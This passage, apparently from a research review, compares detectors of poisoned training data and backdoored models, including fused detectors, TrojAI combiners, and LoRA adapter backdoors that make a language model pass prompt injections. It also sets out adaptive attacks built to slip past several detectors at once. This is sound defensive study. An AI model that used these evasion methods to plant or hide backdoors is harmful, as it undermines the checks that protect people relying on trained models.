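where ŝ is the sample's spectral rank within its own class, from 0 to 1, and f is 1 if activation clustering flags the sample and 0 otherwise. Clustering flags the smaller of a class's two clusters, but only if that cluster holds no more than 35% of the class.

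Tamang used two datasets, CIFAR-10 and PneumoniaMNIST, which has 4,708 small chest X-rays in two classes. The poisoned images had a small bright square in one corner and a changed label. Tamang trained a small network five times in each setting, with different random seeds, and the table gives the averages.

| Dataset | Share poisoned | Spectral AUROC | Clustering recall | Fused AUROC | Attack success |
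|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST | 1% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 | 98.9% |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 5% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 | 99.9% |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 10% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 | 91.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.545 | 0% | 0.545 | 97.2% |

The fused score beat the spectral rank in five of the six settings, by up to 0.15. But much of this gain seems to come from a weakness in how the ranks work.

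Ranking samples within each class gives every class a top 10%, even if the class is clean. Suppose poison makes up a share ε of its class and the spectral method puts all of it at the top. The poisoned images then have ranks spread evenly from 1 − ε to 1, so a random poisoned image outranks a random image from a clean class with a probability of only 1 − ε/2, even though the detector has made no mistake. After allowing for the clean images in the poisoned class, the highest possible AUROC on PneumoniaMNIST is 0.986 at 1% poison, 0.941 at 5% and 0.900 at 10%. The measured values are almost identical, so the spectral method evidently put nearly all of the poison at the top of its class, and clustering mainly showed which class that was.

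For CIFAR-10 the same calculation gives limits of 0.959, 0.851 and 0.778. Most of the fall from 0.934 to 0.811 therefore also comes from the ranking. A spectral score that also recorded how far each class's outliers stood out might have closed much of the gap without a second detector.

The failure at 10% is different, because the spectral AUROC is far below its limit. Adding 5,000 poisoned images to a class of 5,000 makes half of it poison. If the two clusters reflect that division, the smaller one is well above the 35% cutoff, so clustering won't flag it. Tamang confirmed that clustering flagged none of the 50,000 training images in any of the five runs. With f at 0 for every image, the fused score is half the spectral rank, so it puts the images in the same order and has the same AUROC.

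Tamang does not explain why the spectral method failed. The likely reason is that clean and poisoned samples get similar spectral scores when half of a class is poison. The two detectors look for different patterns, but both need the poison to be a minority of its class. The backdoor worked 97.2% of the time.

Tamang also tried flagging an image only if clustering flagged it and its spectral rank was in the top 10% of its class. In one PneumoniaMNIST run with 5% poison, this agreement rule caught 61.7% of the poisoned images, while clustering alone caught 100%. Neither raised a false alarm, so the second check lowered recall without any benefit. Because of the 10% cutoff, the rule could flag at most 145 of the target class's 1,449 images, but 235 were poisoned. All 145 it flagged were poisoned, which is 61.7% of 235. A looser cutoff could have caught more.

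### Was fusion better than clustering alone?

Tamang never shows that the fused score beats clustering alone, and doesn't claim that it does. The paper reports AUROC for the fused score and recall for clustering, and treats the two as impossible to compare. A rough comparison is possible, though, because a yes-or-no flag also has an AUROC. If ties count as half, it is

(1 + R − F) / 2,

where R is recall and F is the false-positive rate. On CIFAR-10 with 1% poison, this gives clustering at most 0.958, slightly below the fused score's 0.968. On PneumoniaMNIST with 10% poison, where clustering raised no false alarms, it gives 0.998, slightly above the fused score's 0.996. On CIFAR-10 with 5% poison, clustering would have 0.980 if it raised no false alarms, compared with 0.963 for the fused score, and would fall behind only if it flagged more than about 3.4% of the clean images.

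Fusion might help or hurt a little, depending on the setting. It can hurt when the poisoned images that clustering misses also have low spectral ranks, because the fused score then places them below most clean images. None of these figures shows which method would catch more poison at a fixed false-positive rate, which a defender would want to know.

The runs without poison show that including clustering can cause false alarms. On PneumoniaMNIST, clustering flagged nothing in any of the five runs. On CIFAR-10, it flagged nothing in three runs but flagged 3.46% and 3.00% of the images in the other two (1,731 and 1,499 clean images). The average over the five CIFAR-10 runs was 1.3%, though no single run had a rate close to that. Only the random seed differed between runs, and Tamang has no explanation for the difference. A defender who ran the detector once could not tell whether it was one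 of the runs with false alarms.

The scores in a combined detector need not be weighted equally. *DUP* (2025), a defence for text models, combines a static and a dynamic anomaly score and tests weights from 0.5 to 1.0. The results were sensitive to the weight, and most models did best or nearly best at 0.9. In those tests, a small contribution from the second score was enough, and too much could add noise.

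*SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) combines spectral signatures and activation clustering in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without sharing their data. Each participant picks out suspicious samples with both methods and trains a small generator to imitate them. The central server then uses the generators to remove the backdoor from the finished model. This cut attack success to as little as 3.88%, with up to 40% of participants malicious. That number measures the whole defence, including the removal step, so it is weak evidence about how well the two detectors work together.

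### Combining detectors of poisoned models

The largest experiments on combining detectors are about detecting whether a whole trained model contains a backdoor, so they give little evidence of how well a hybrid would find individual poisoned samples. But they test several fusion rules on many detectors, which nobody seems to have done on the same scale for training data.

The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a programme called TrojAI, in which teams submitted detectors and the organisers tested them on sets of clean and backdoored models. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes attempts to combine the submissions. Each detector had given every model a probability of being backdoored. The researchers trained a combiner on these probabilities for one set of models and tested it on another set that the teams had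 never had access to.

They scored the results by cross-entropy, the average of −log q, where q is the probability given to the right answer. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.693. One type of combiner was a random forest, which averages many small decision trees, each built from a random selection of the data. LASSO, another type, is a weighted sum that drops detectors of little use. They also tried a support vector machine, or SVM, a more complex method. The researchers built random forests for only two of the rounds:

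| Method | Round 3, image models | Round 6, text models |
|---|---|---|
| Best single detector | 0.293 | 0.296 |
| Random forest, all detectors | 0.148 | 0.203 |
| Random forest, selected detectors | 0.149 | 0.218 |
| LASSO | 0.171 | 0.343 |
| SVM | 0.232 | 0.337 |

In round 3, the forest's cross-entropy loss was 0.148, about half the best single detector's 0.293. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 86% and 75% for the right answer. The comparison favors the single detector, because it was chosen for doing best on the final test.

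The variety of detectors seems to have mattered more than their number. Round 3 had 17 eligible detectors from three teams. Forests that each used only one team's detectors scored 0.233, 0.295 and 0.380, so two of the three were no better than the best single detector. Five detectors drawn from all three teams did as well as the full 17. In round 6, the full set of seven had a slightly lower loss than a selection of four but was less reliable. When the researchers repeated the experiment on 1,000 random subsets of the data, the worst result was 0.499 for the full set and 0.327 for the selection.

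The other two combiners, LASSO and the SVM, did worse on new models. On the models used to train them, LASSO or the SVM beat the best single detector in all nine rounds, but on new models one of them did so in only five. In round 2, LASSO's loss rose from 0.267 on the training models to 0.716 on the new ones, which is worse than answering 50% every time. Reese and colleagues blame overfitting, made worse by how similar the detectors were. The average correlation between pairs of detectors ranged from 0.68 to 0.87 across rounds and sets of models.

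In round 6, the random forest did well with the same detectors that LASSO and the SVM combined badly, so whether a combination is useful can depend on the fusion rule. However, all three methods needed labelled examples of backdoored models, and the new models came from the same round of the competition as the training ones, so the results don't show how well a combiner would work on an unfamiliar kind of attack. Cross-entropy also reflects both missed backdoors and false alarms, so the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from reducing each.

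*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) reports a similar result for a detector that looks for several kinds of anomaly in a model's weights, tested on 780 backdoored models. Some indicators had little value alone, and using all of them gave good and stable accuracy. But dropping redundant or harmful indicators improved the results, and the best selection depended on the dataset and the model's architecture.

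How much a second signal adds can also depend on how many suspects the defender has time to check. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a method for finding which of a language model's tasks an attacker has poisoned. The method ranks the tasks by how much the model's outputs differ from a reference model's. In a small test on three poisoned Llama models, signals from inside the model put the poisoned task in the top three in one or two cases where the output score did not. These internal signals added nothing when the list included the top ten tasks.

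### Six backdoors that one test missed

LoRA adapters are small files of weight changes that people download to adapt a language model to a task. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained 34 of them for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, to recognise prompt injections. Lelle used 15 to 24 poisoned examples to plant a backdoor in 30 of the adapters and left the other four clean. The backdoor made the model call an injection harmless if a particular citation of an internet standard came before it.

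Lelle's behavioural test puts each phrase from a set in front of known injections and records how often the adapter lets them through. It summarises the results as the average rate over all the phrases and the gap between the highest rate and that average. When the set included other citations of internet standards, either measure alone separated the poisoned adapters from the clean ones perfectly. Without those citations, the gap caught 25 of the 30 poisoned adapters and the average caught 26, with no false alarms.

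The weight check doesn't run the model. It measures how large the adapter's changes are in each of 196 parts of the model, then calculates how much those sizes vary. Lelle lists six poisoned adapters that the behavioural test missed, and the weight check caught all six. One behavioural number missed five adapters and the other missed four, so the six are probably those that at least one of them missed. If so, both numbers missed the same three adapters, and combining them would have caught 27 of the 30 without the weight check.

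When either the behavioural test or the weight check could flag an adapter, the combination caught all 30 backdoors. The weight check alone also caught all 30 and flagged none of the clean adapters, so the behavioural test added nothing to detection on these 34 adapters. It can still help to show what triggers a backdoor.

The zero false alarms are also close to meaningless. Lelle set each threshold at the highest score among the four clean adapters, then counted false alarms on the same four, which guaranteed a count of zero. If a fifth clean adapter is no different from the first four, it has a one-in-five chance of scoring highest, so the expected false-positive rate on new clean adapters is about 20% for each check and between 20% and 40% for the two together. Lelle acknowledges that four clean adapters are too few to represent clean adapters in general.

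In later tests on other adapters, the behavioural test became more useful than the weight check. On a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, the weight check's AUROC fell from 1.000 to 0.65. The behavioural test, with its threshold unchanged, flagged all six poisoned adapters that Lelle ran it on and passed the one clean adapter. The weight threshold also depended on the adapter's rank, a setting that controls how complex its changes can be. A threshold set at rank 16 caught no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32.

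These results support using both checks more strongly than the original 34 adapters did, because each check worked in some cases where the other had trouble. But the "any" rule flags an adapter if either check does, so at rank 32 with the old threshold it would have flagged every clean adapter, however well the behavioural test worked.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have combined a likelihood score, a clustering detector and a gradient detector and compared the hybrid with each of the three alone. Tamang's test used two activation signals and one kind of trigger. Yuan and colleagues and *RPP* compare more signals but run each detector separately. TrojAI combined many detectors, but they examine models rather than samples.

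The detector comparisons can't show whether a combination would catch more poisoned samples or how many false alarms it would raise, because they report totals and not how much the detectors' catches and false alarms overlap. Measuring that overlap requires every detector's score for every sample.

A useful experiment would use one language model and poison copies of one fine-tuning dataset in different ways. The attacks should include a rare-word trigger, a fluent trigger with answers that look correct, and a preference spread thinly as in Phantom Transfer. The share of poison should range from about 0.1% to more than half, because the results above varied so much with it. Some copies should have no poison. Each setting should be run with several random seeds, because an average can hide runs like Tamang's two bad ones.

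The researchers would score every sample with all three signals and test each one alone, each pair and all three together. They would set the thresholds on separate clean data, so that every version flags the same share of clean samples, such as 1%. They should also hold back some of the attacks until they have chosen the detectors, weights and fusion rule. They should choose the single detector for comparison before seeing those attacks too, because a defender can't pick the best one for an attack that hasn't happened yet.

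Comparing the mixed hybrid with a detector combining three versions of the same signal, such as three gradient detectors, would help explain any gain. If the two do equally well on the same tests, the benefit comes from averaging out noise rather than from using different kinds of evidence. TrojAI's single-team forests served roughly this purpose.

After filtering, the researchers would retrain the model and measure the attack success rate. As a control, they would do the same after removing an equal number of samples at random. Measuring recall alone would not be enough, as GraCeFul's translation tests showed.

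Most of the computation would go into training the models and computing the gradients. Once the scores exist, trying another fusion rule takes almost no computation, and the TrojAI researchers worked from stored outputs without rerunning any detector. The clean test set would have to be large, though. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 10,000 clean samples produce only about ten false alarms, and chance alone would often move that number by three or more. With 100,000 samples, the expected number is 100, give or take about ten, which is precise enough to tell a rate of 0.1% from 0.15%.

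## Do combinations hold against an attacker who knows every detector?

Most of the attacks described so far were not designed to evade a particular set of detectors. An adaptive attacker knows which detectors are in use and plants only poison that passes them, much as Draganov and colleagues screened Phantom Transfer's answers with a judge. Each extra detector adds a test the poison must pass, but how much this hampers the attacker depends on whether passing one test makes it harder to pass another.

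### Five detectors and one attacker

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2022), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, first posted in 2018, built attacks to pass five simple detectors. Each detector flags samples that are extreme on one measure:

- distance from the centre of the sample's class
- the same distance, measured only along the line between the two class centres
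- loss under a model trained on all the data
- how far the sample lies outside the main directions of variation, found by singular value decomposition
- distance from the sample's nearest neighbours

With 3% poison, test error rose from 3% to 24% on Enron spam and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews. The same detectors defeated older attacks that did not account for them.

Koh and colleagues ran the detectors one at a time, so they did not test a hybrid directly. But they designed the poison to pass all five, so running the five together at the same thresholds would probably have removed little more of it. The last two detectors hardly restricted the attacker. A nearest-neighbour detector, for example, flags isolated samples, and these attacks placed poisoned samples close to one another.

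The attacker in these experiments had the unusual advantage of knowing the clean data, the test set and the training procedure. The models were linear classifiers, which are much simpler than neural networks. The attacker aimed to raise the overall error, which is easier to notice than a backdoor. On two other datasets, the first two detectors together were enough to limit the damage, so a combination of simple detectors can sometimes hold even against an attacker who knows about it.

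### The overlap argument

The reply on behalf of hybrids can be made exact. Let Aₖ be the set of samples that detector k lets through, and let D(A) be the most damage an attacker can do with poison chosen from a set A. Under the "any" rule, a poisoned sample survives only if every detector lets it through, so the attacker has to choose from the overlap:

A_all = A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ A_K.

Everything in the overlap is also in each separate set. The attacker could therefore have used the same poison against any one of the detectors alone, which means that

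D(A_all) ≤ the smallest of D(A₁), …, D(A_K).

Adding a detector can't improve the attacker's best result, however poor that detector is.

Other fusion rules don't have this property. Under the "all" rule, the attacker has to evade only one detector and can choose the easiest. Under a majority vote of five, poison can trip two detectors and still get through. In a weighted sum, a very low score on one signal can offset a high score on another. The rules that reduce false alarms the most are therefore riskier against an adaptive attacker. Requiring both GradSentry and GraCeFul to flag a sample would have worked well on the WebQA data, but an attacker who knew the rule would need to evade only one of them.

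The inequality doesn't show how much another detector helps. Suppose each sample has two features, x and y, and the damage from a poisoned sample is x + y. One detector accepts samples with x up to 2, and another accepts samples with y up to 2. Either detector alone leaves the damage unlimited, because the attacker can make the other feature as large as they like. Together they limit it to 4. A third detector that accepts x + y up to 5 adds nothing, because every sample that passes the first two also passes it. If it accepted only up to 3, it would reduce the maximum damage by a quarter. The nearest-neighbour and singular-value detectors in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* came close to adding nothing.

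### Where the argument breaks

A defender with a fixed allowance of false alarms has to raise the existing thresholds when adding a detector, but the overlap argument assumes they stay the same. Suppose a single detector flags the top 1% of clean samples and their scores follow a bell curve, which puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If five detectors share the 1% equally, each can flag about 0.2%, and the threshold rises to 2.88. Adding the other four detectors therefore weakens the defence against an attacker whom only the first one restricts, because that attacker's scores can now go about 24% further above the mean without being flagged.

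It also assumes that the attacker can't move the thresholds. Koh and colleagues fitted their detectors on data that already contained the poison, as a defender without trusted samples would have to. Consider a rule that flags any sample more than three standard deviations from the class mean. Let the clean samples have a standard deviation of s, and let poison make up a share ε of the class, all at one point a distance d from the clean mean. The poison pulls the mean towards itself by εd and raises the variance to (1 − ε)(s² + εd²). Its measured distance from the new mean, in standard deviations, is

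√(1 − ε) · d / √(s² + εd²), which is always less than √((1 − ε)/ε).

At 10% poison, the limit is exactly 3, so the rule cannot flag the poison, no matter how far away it is. At 1%, the limit is about 10, and the rule can work. Several detectors fitted this way on the same data can all fail together. Using the robust estimators in SPECTRE or a trusted reference set can avoid this problem.

The order in which detectors run can matter too. If a class has 520 clean samples and 480 poisoned ones that form two distinct clusters, activation clustering would correctly remove the smaller, poisoned cluster. But if another detector runs first and wrongly removes 52 clean samples (10%) without catching any poison, the clean cluster shrinks to 468 samples and becomes the smaller one. Activation clustering then removes it and leaves all the poison. Running both detectors on the original dataset and then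 removing everything that either flagged would avoid this.

Even then, the defender loses clean data, as Koh and colleagues mention in a footnote. D depends on the remaining clean samples as well as on the poison, so the inequality is a fair comparison only if those clean samples are the same. If five detectors each discard 5% of the clean data and their errors are independent, together they discard 23%. With 10,000 clean samples and 300 poisoned ones that pass every test, the poison would grow from 3% to 3.9% of the size of the clean data. Losing unusual but important samples could also raise the error without any attack.

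### When detectors share an assumption

An attacker's task is easier if one change to the poison defeats several detectors. Detectors that look for separate groups in a model's representations are an obvious target, because poison whose representations blend in with those of clean data could pass all of them.

*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) introduced two attacks that create such poison, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch. Both have since become standard tests. They make the trigger a less dominant signal during training, so the model has to combine it with the ordinary contents of the picture. They also vary how the trigger appears, so the poisoned samples are less likely to form a tight cluster. The attacker controls the data but not the training process.

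The main test used CIFAR-10 with 150 mislabelled images, which is 0.3% of the training set. This is the share of them that each detector caught, with an ordinary patch and an ordinary blended trigger for comparison:

| Detector | Ordinary patch | Ordinary blend | Adaptive-Patch | Adaptive-Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 98.0% | 53.8% | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| Activation clustering | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
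| SCAn | 99.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 100% | 96.4% | 0% | 6.9% |

Qi and colleagues ran the four detectors separately. Based on their recall figures, the "any" rule would have caught at most 20% of the Adaptive-Blend images and 10% of the Adaptive-Patch ones, and only if no two detectors caught the same image. After filtering by any one detector, Adaptive-Patch still worked at least 93% of the time and Adaptive-Blend at least 62%. Two of the four detectors, spectral signatures and activation clustering, use the signals that Tamang fused, but Tamang did not test the fused score against an adaptive attacker.

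A more varied hybrid would have done only a little better. Qi and colleagues also tried STRIP, which checks how predictions change when images are overlaid on one another, and the loss-based Anti-Backdoor Learning. STRIP caught 21% of the Adaptive-Patch images and 0.7% of the Adaptive-Blend ones, while flagging about 10% of the clean data. Anti-Backdoor Learning caught essentially none. With these two added to the other four, the "any" rule could catch at most 31% of the Adaptive-Patch images and 21% of the Adaptive-Blend ones, while discarding up to 17% of the clean data. At least 100 of the 150 poisoned images would remain in either case.

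Those two extra failures have somewhat different causes. Even with the ordinary patch, only 4% of the images that Anti-Backdoor Learning set aside were poisoned, so its failure was due more to the small amount of poison than to the disguise. None of the six detectors used per-sample gradients, and the attacks were not designed to evade detectors that do.

### What hiding costs the attacker

Evading the detectors made the attack weaker. Without a defence, the ordinary blended trigger succeeded 89% of the time and Adaptive-Blend 76.5%. As Qi and colleagues strengthened the disguise, SPECTRE's recall fell from 67% to zero, but the attack's success rate without a defence also fell, from 89% to 57%.

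The attacker also has to keep the amount of poison small. The attacks became much easier to detect with 1,000 mislabelled images instead of 150, because the model learns a strong signal for a trigger that appears often enough. This helps to explain why SCAn caught none of the 150 images here but over 99% of about 5,000 poisoned images in the comparison by Yuan and colleagues, which used an attack of the same name. High recall against a supposedly adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence that a detector would catch an attacker who is free to use less poison.

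The disguise did not work equally well everywhere. On a different network design, VGG-16, spectral signatures caught 53% of the Adaptive-Patch images and 59% of the Adaptive-Blend ones. On the GTSRB traffic signs they caught 74% of the Adaptive-Patch images, though they also flagged 25% of the clean ones. The attack is less reliable when the attacker knows every detector but not which model the defender will train. When Qi and colleagues used the true labels to find the line that best separated poisoned from clean representations on CIFAR-10, they still found some difference that the detectors had missed.

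A check after training can impose a further cost. STRIP can also screen the inputs to a finished model, and in that role it caught 99% of inputs carrying Adaptive-Patch's usual trigger, with a false-positive rate of 10%. The attacker can use a fainter trigger:

| Trigger at test time | Attack success | Caught by STRIP |
|---|---|---|
| Usual pair of patches | 97.5% | 99.0% |
| A different pair | 86.5% | 70.0% |
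| The usual pair, partly transparent | 59.7% | 35.0% |
| One patch | 25.6% | 5.3% |

With the partly transparent pair, 59.7% of attempts succeed and STRIP catches only 35%, so at least about 25% must both succeed and escape it. That is a serious weakness, but the rate is far below 97.5%. STRIP detects the same features that make the trigger work, so using it as a second check restricts the attacker in a way that a fifth detector based on representations might not.

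### One attack against six detectors of poisoned models

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, looked for a common cause behind all these failures. They treat the backdoor as a second task that the model learns alongside its ordinary one, and ask how different the two tasks are. For two distributions P and Q over inputs and outputs, their distance is

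d(P, Q) = the largest possible value of [average of h under P − average of h under Q],

where h can be any function that gives each example a number between 0 and 1. A distance of 0 means that the tasks are identical.

This definition also puts a limit on hybrids. Let P be the distribution of poisoned samples and Q that of clean ones, and let h be 1 for every sample that a detector flags and 0 for the rest. The difference between the averages is then recall minus the false-positive rate, so

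R ≤ F + d(P, Q).

A hybrid's final decision is also a flag, so once its thresholds are set, the limit applies however many detectors it combines and whatever fusion rule it uses, as long as it judges each sample on its own. If d is 0.2, no hybrid with a false-positive rate of 1% can catch more than 21% of the poison. For a fixed trigger that never occurs in clean data, d is close to 1 and a perfect detector exists in principle, but the defender doesn't know which h to use. The limit is more worrying when the poison spreads a preference thinly over ordinary answers, because d may then be small.

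Tang and colleagues designed an attack, TSA, to bring the two tasks close together. They trained 200 clean models on each of four image datasets, and 200 backdoored models for each of six attacks on each dataset. They then ran six detectors that try to tell backdoored models from clean ones. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the detectors' accuracy against three of the attacks was:

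| Detector | What it looks for | BadNets | WB | TSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-ARM | A small trigger that it can reconstruct | 100% | 79.5% | 59.3% |
| MNTD | Inputs that a backdoored model answers differently | 100% | 86.0% | 51.3% |
| ABS | Single neurons with too much effect | 100% | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| TND | Unusual responses to small changes in the input | 100% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| SCAn | Two groups in one class's representations | 100% | 70.3% | 63.3% |
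| Activation clustering | The same | 98.0% | 59.8% | 55.3% |

WB was built to hide in the model's representations, and it greatly weakened the two detectors that examine them. MNTD still reached 86% accuracy, so a defender with several detectors could still rely on it. Against TSA, the defender had no good alternative, because no detector exceeded 65% accuracy on any of the four datasets.

Tang and colleagues note that a defender might use a "cocktail" of methods, but they measured only the best single detector. A rough calculation suggests that voting would have helped little. If the best three detectors on CIFAR-10 made independent errors and were equally accurate on clean and backdoored models, a majority vote would be right 63.7% of the time, compared with 63.3% for SCAn alone. Combining the detectors' scores might work better than combining their yes-or-no answers.

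Across the six attacks and four datasets, the estimated distance between the tasks correlated at 0.98 with the best detector's accuracy, rescaled so that guessing counts as 0. Most of the attacks had a distance close to 1, so this correlation depends heavily on WB and TSA. In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers varied TSA's distance in nine steps on CIFAR-10, using the two detectors that had done best against it, and the correlation was again 0.98. At the smaller distances, the detectors did worse than the distance alone would predict, so better detectors may be possible.

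Tang and colleagues suggest that a better detector would look at differences in inputs and outputs together, since existing ones concentrate on one or the other, but they did not build one. This is an argument for a hybrid in the form of a single detector, not a vote between two.

The TSA attacker is also more powerful than someone who only poisons a dataset, because they control the training and deliver a finished model. That control seems to let them hide the attack while giving up much less of its success. With poison equal to 0.5% of one class, TSA worked 79% of the time and WB only 8%. Qi and colleagues' attackers controlled only the data and had to give up some success to avoid detection. The TSA results therefore apply more directly to a downloaded model than to one the defender trains.

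### Combined defences against altered inputs

Researchers faced the same question earlier with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a trained model give a wrong answer. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) examined three combined defences. Two had components chosen to work well together, and the third joined three independent defences. An adaptive attacker beat all three combinations, and each of their components, with small changes to the inputs.

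*ATHENA* (2020) argues for using many more. It can, for example, train each classifier on a differently transformed copy of the data and then combine their answers by majority vote. Two or three transformations are unlikely to work against every type of attack, so it relies on a large and varied set whose members make up for one another's weaknesses. This is the same coverage argument made for hybrids, and it is weaker when the attacker can design the input against the whole set, as He and colleagues allowed.

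Their result is a warning for poison detection, but the two problems differ in ways that sometimes help the defender and sometimes the attacker. Someone altering a test input faces a fixed model, needs only one success, and can test the input before using it if they have a copy of the model and its defences. A poisoner usually has to commit to the samples before training, without knowing exactly which model will learn from them or what other data it will see. The poison must also still work after training, and the defender can examine all of it together. But the poisoner can often choose what the samples contain, whereas an adversarial example has to stay close to a particular picture. The poisoner can also add samples to replace those they expect to lose, although this may make the whole group easier to find.
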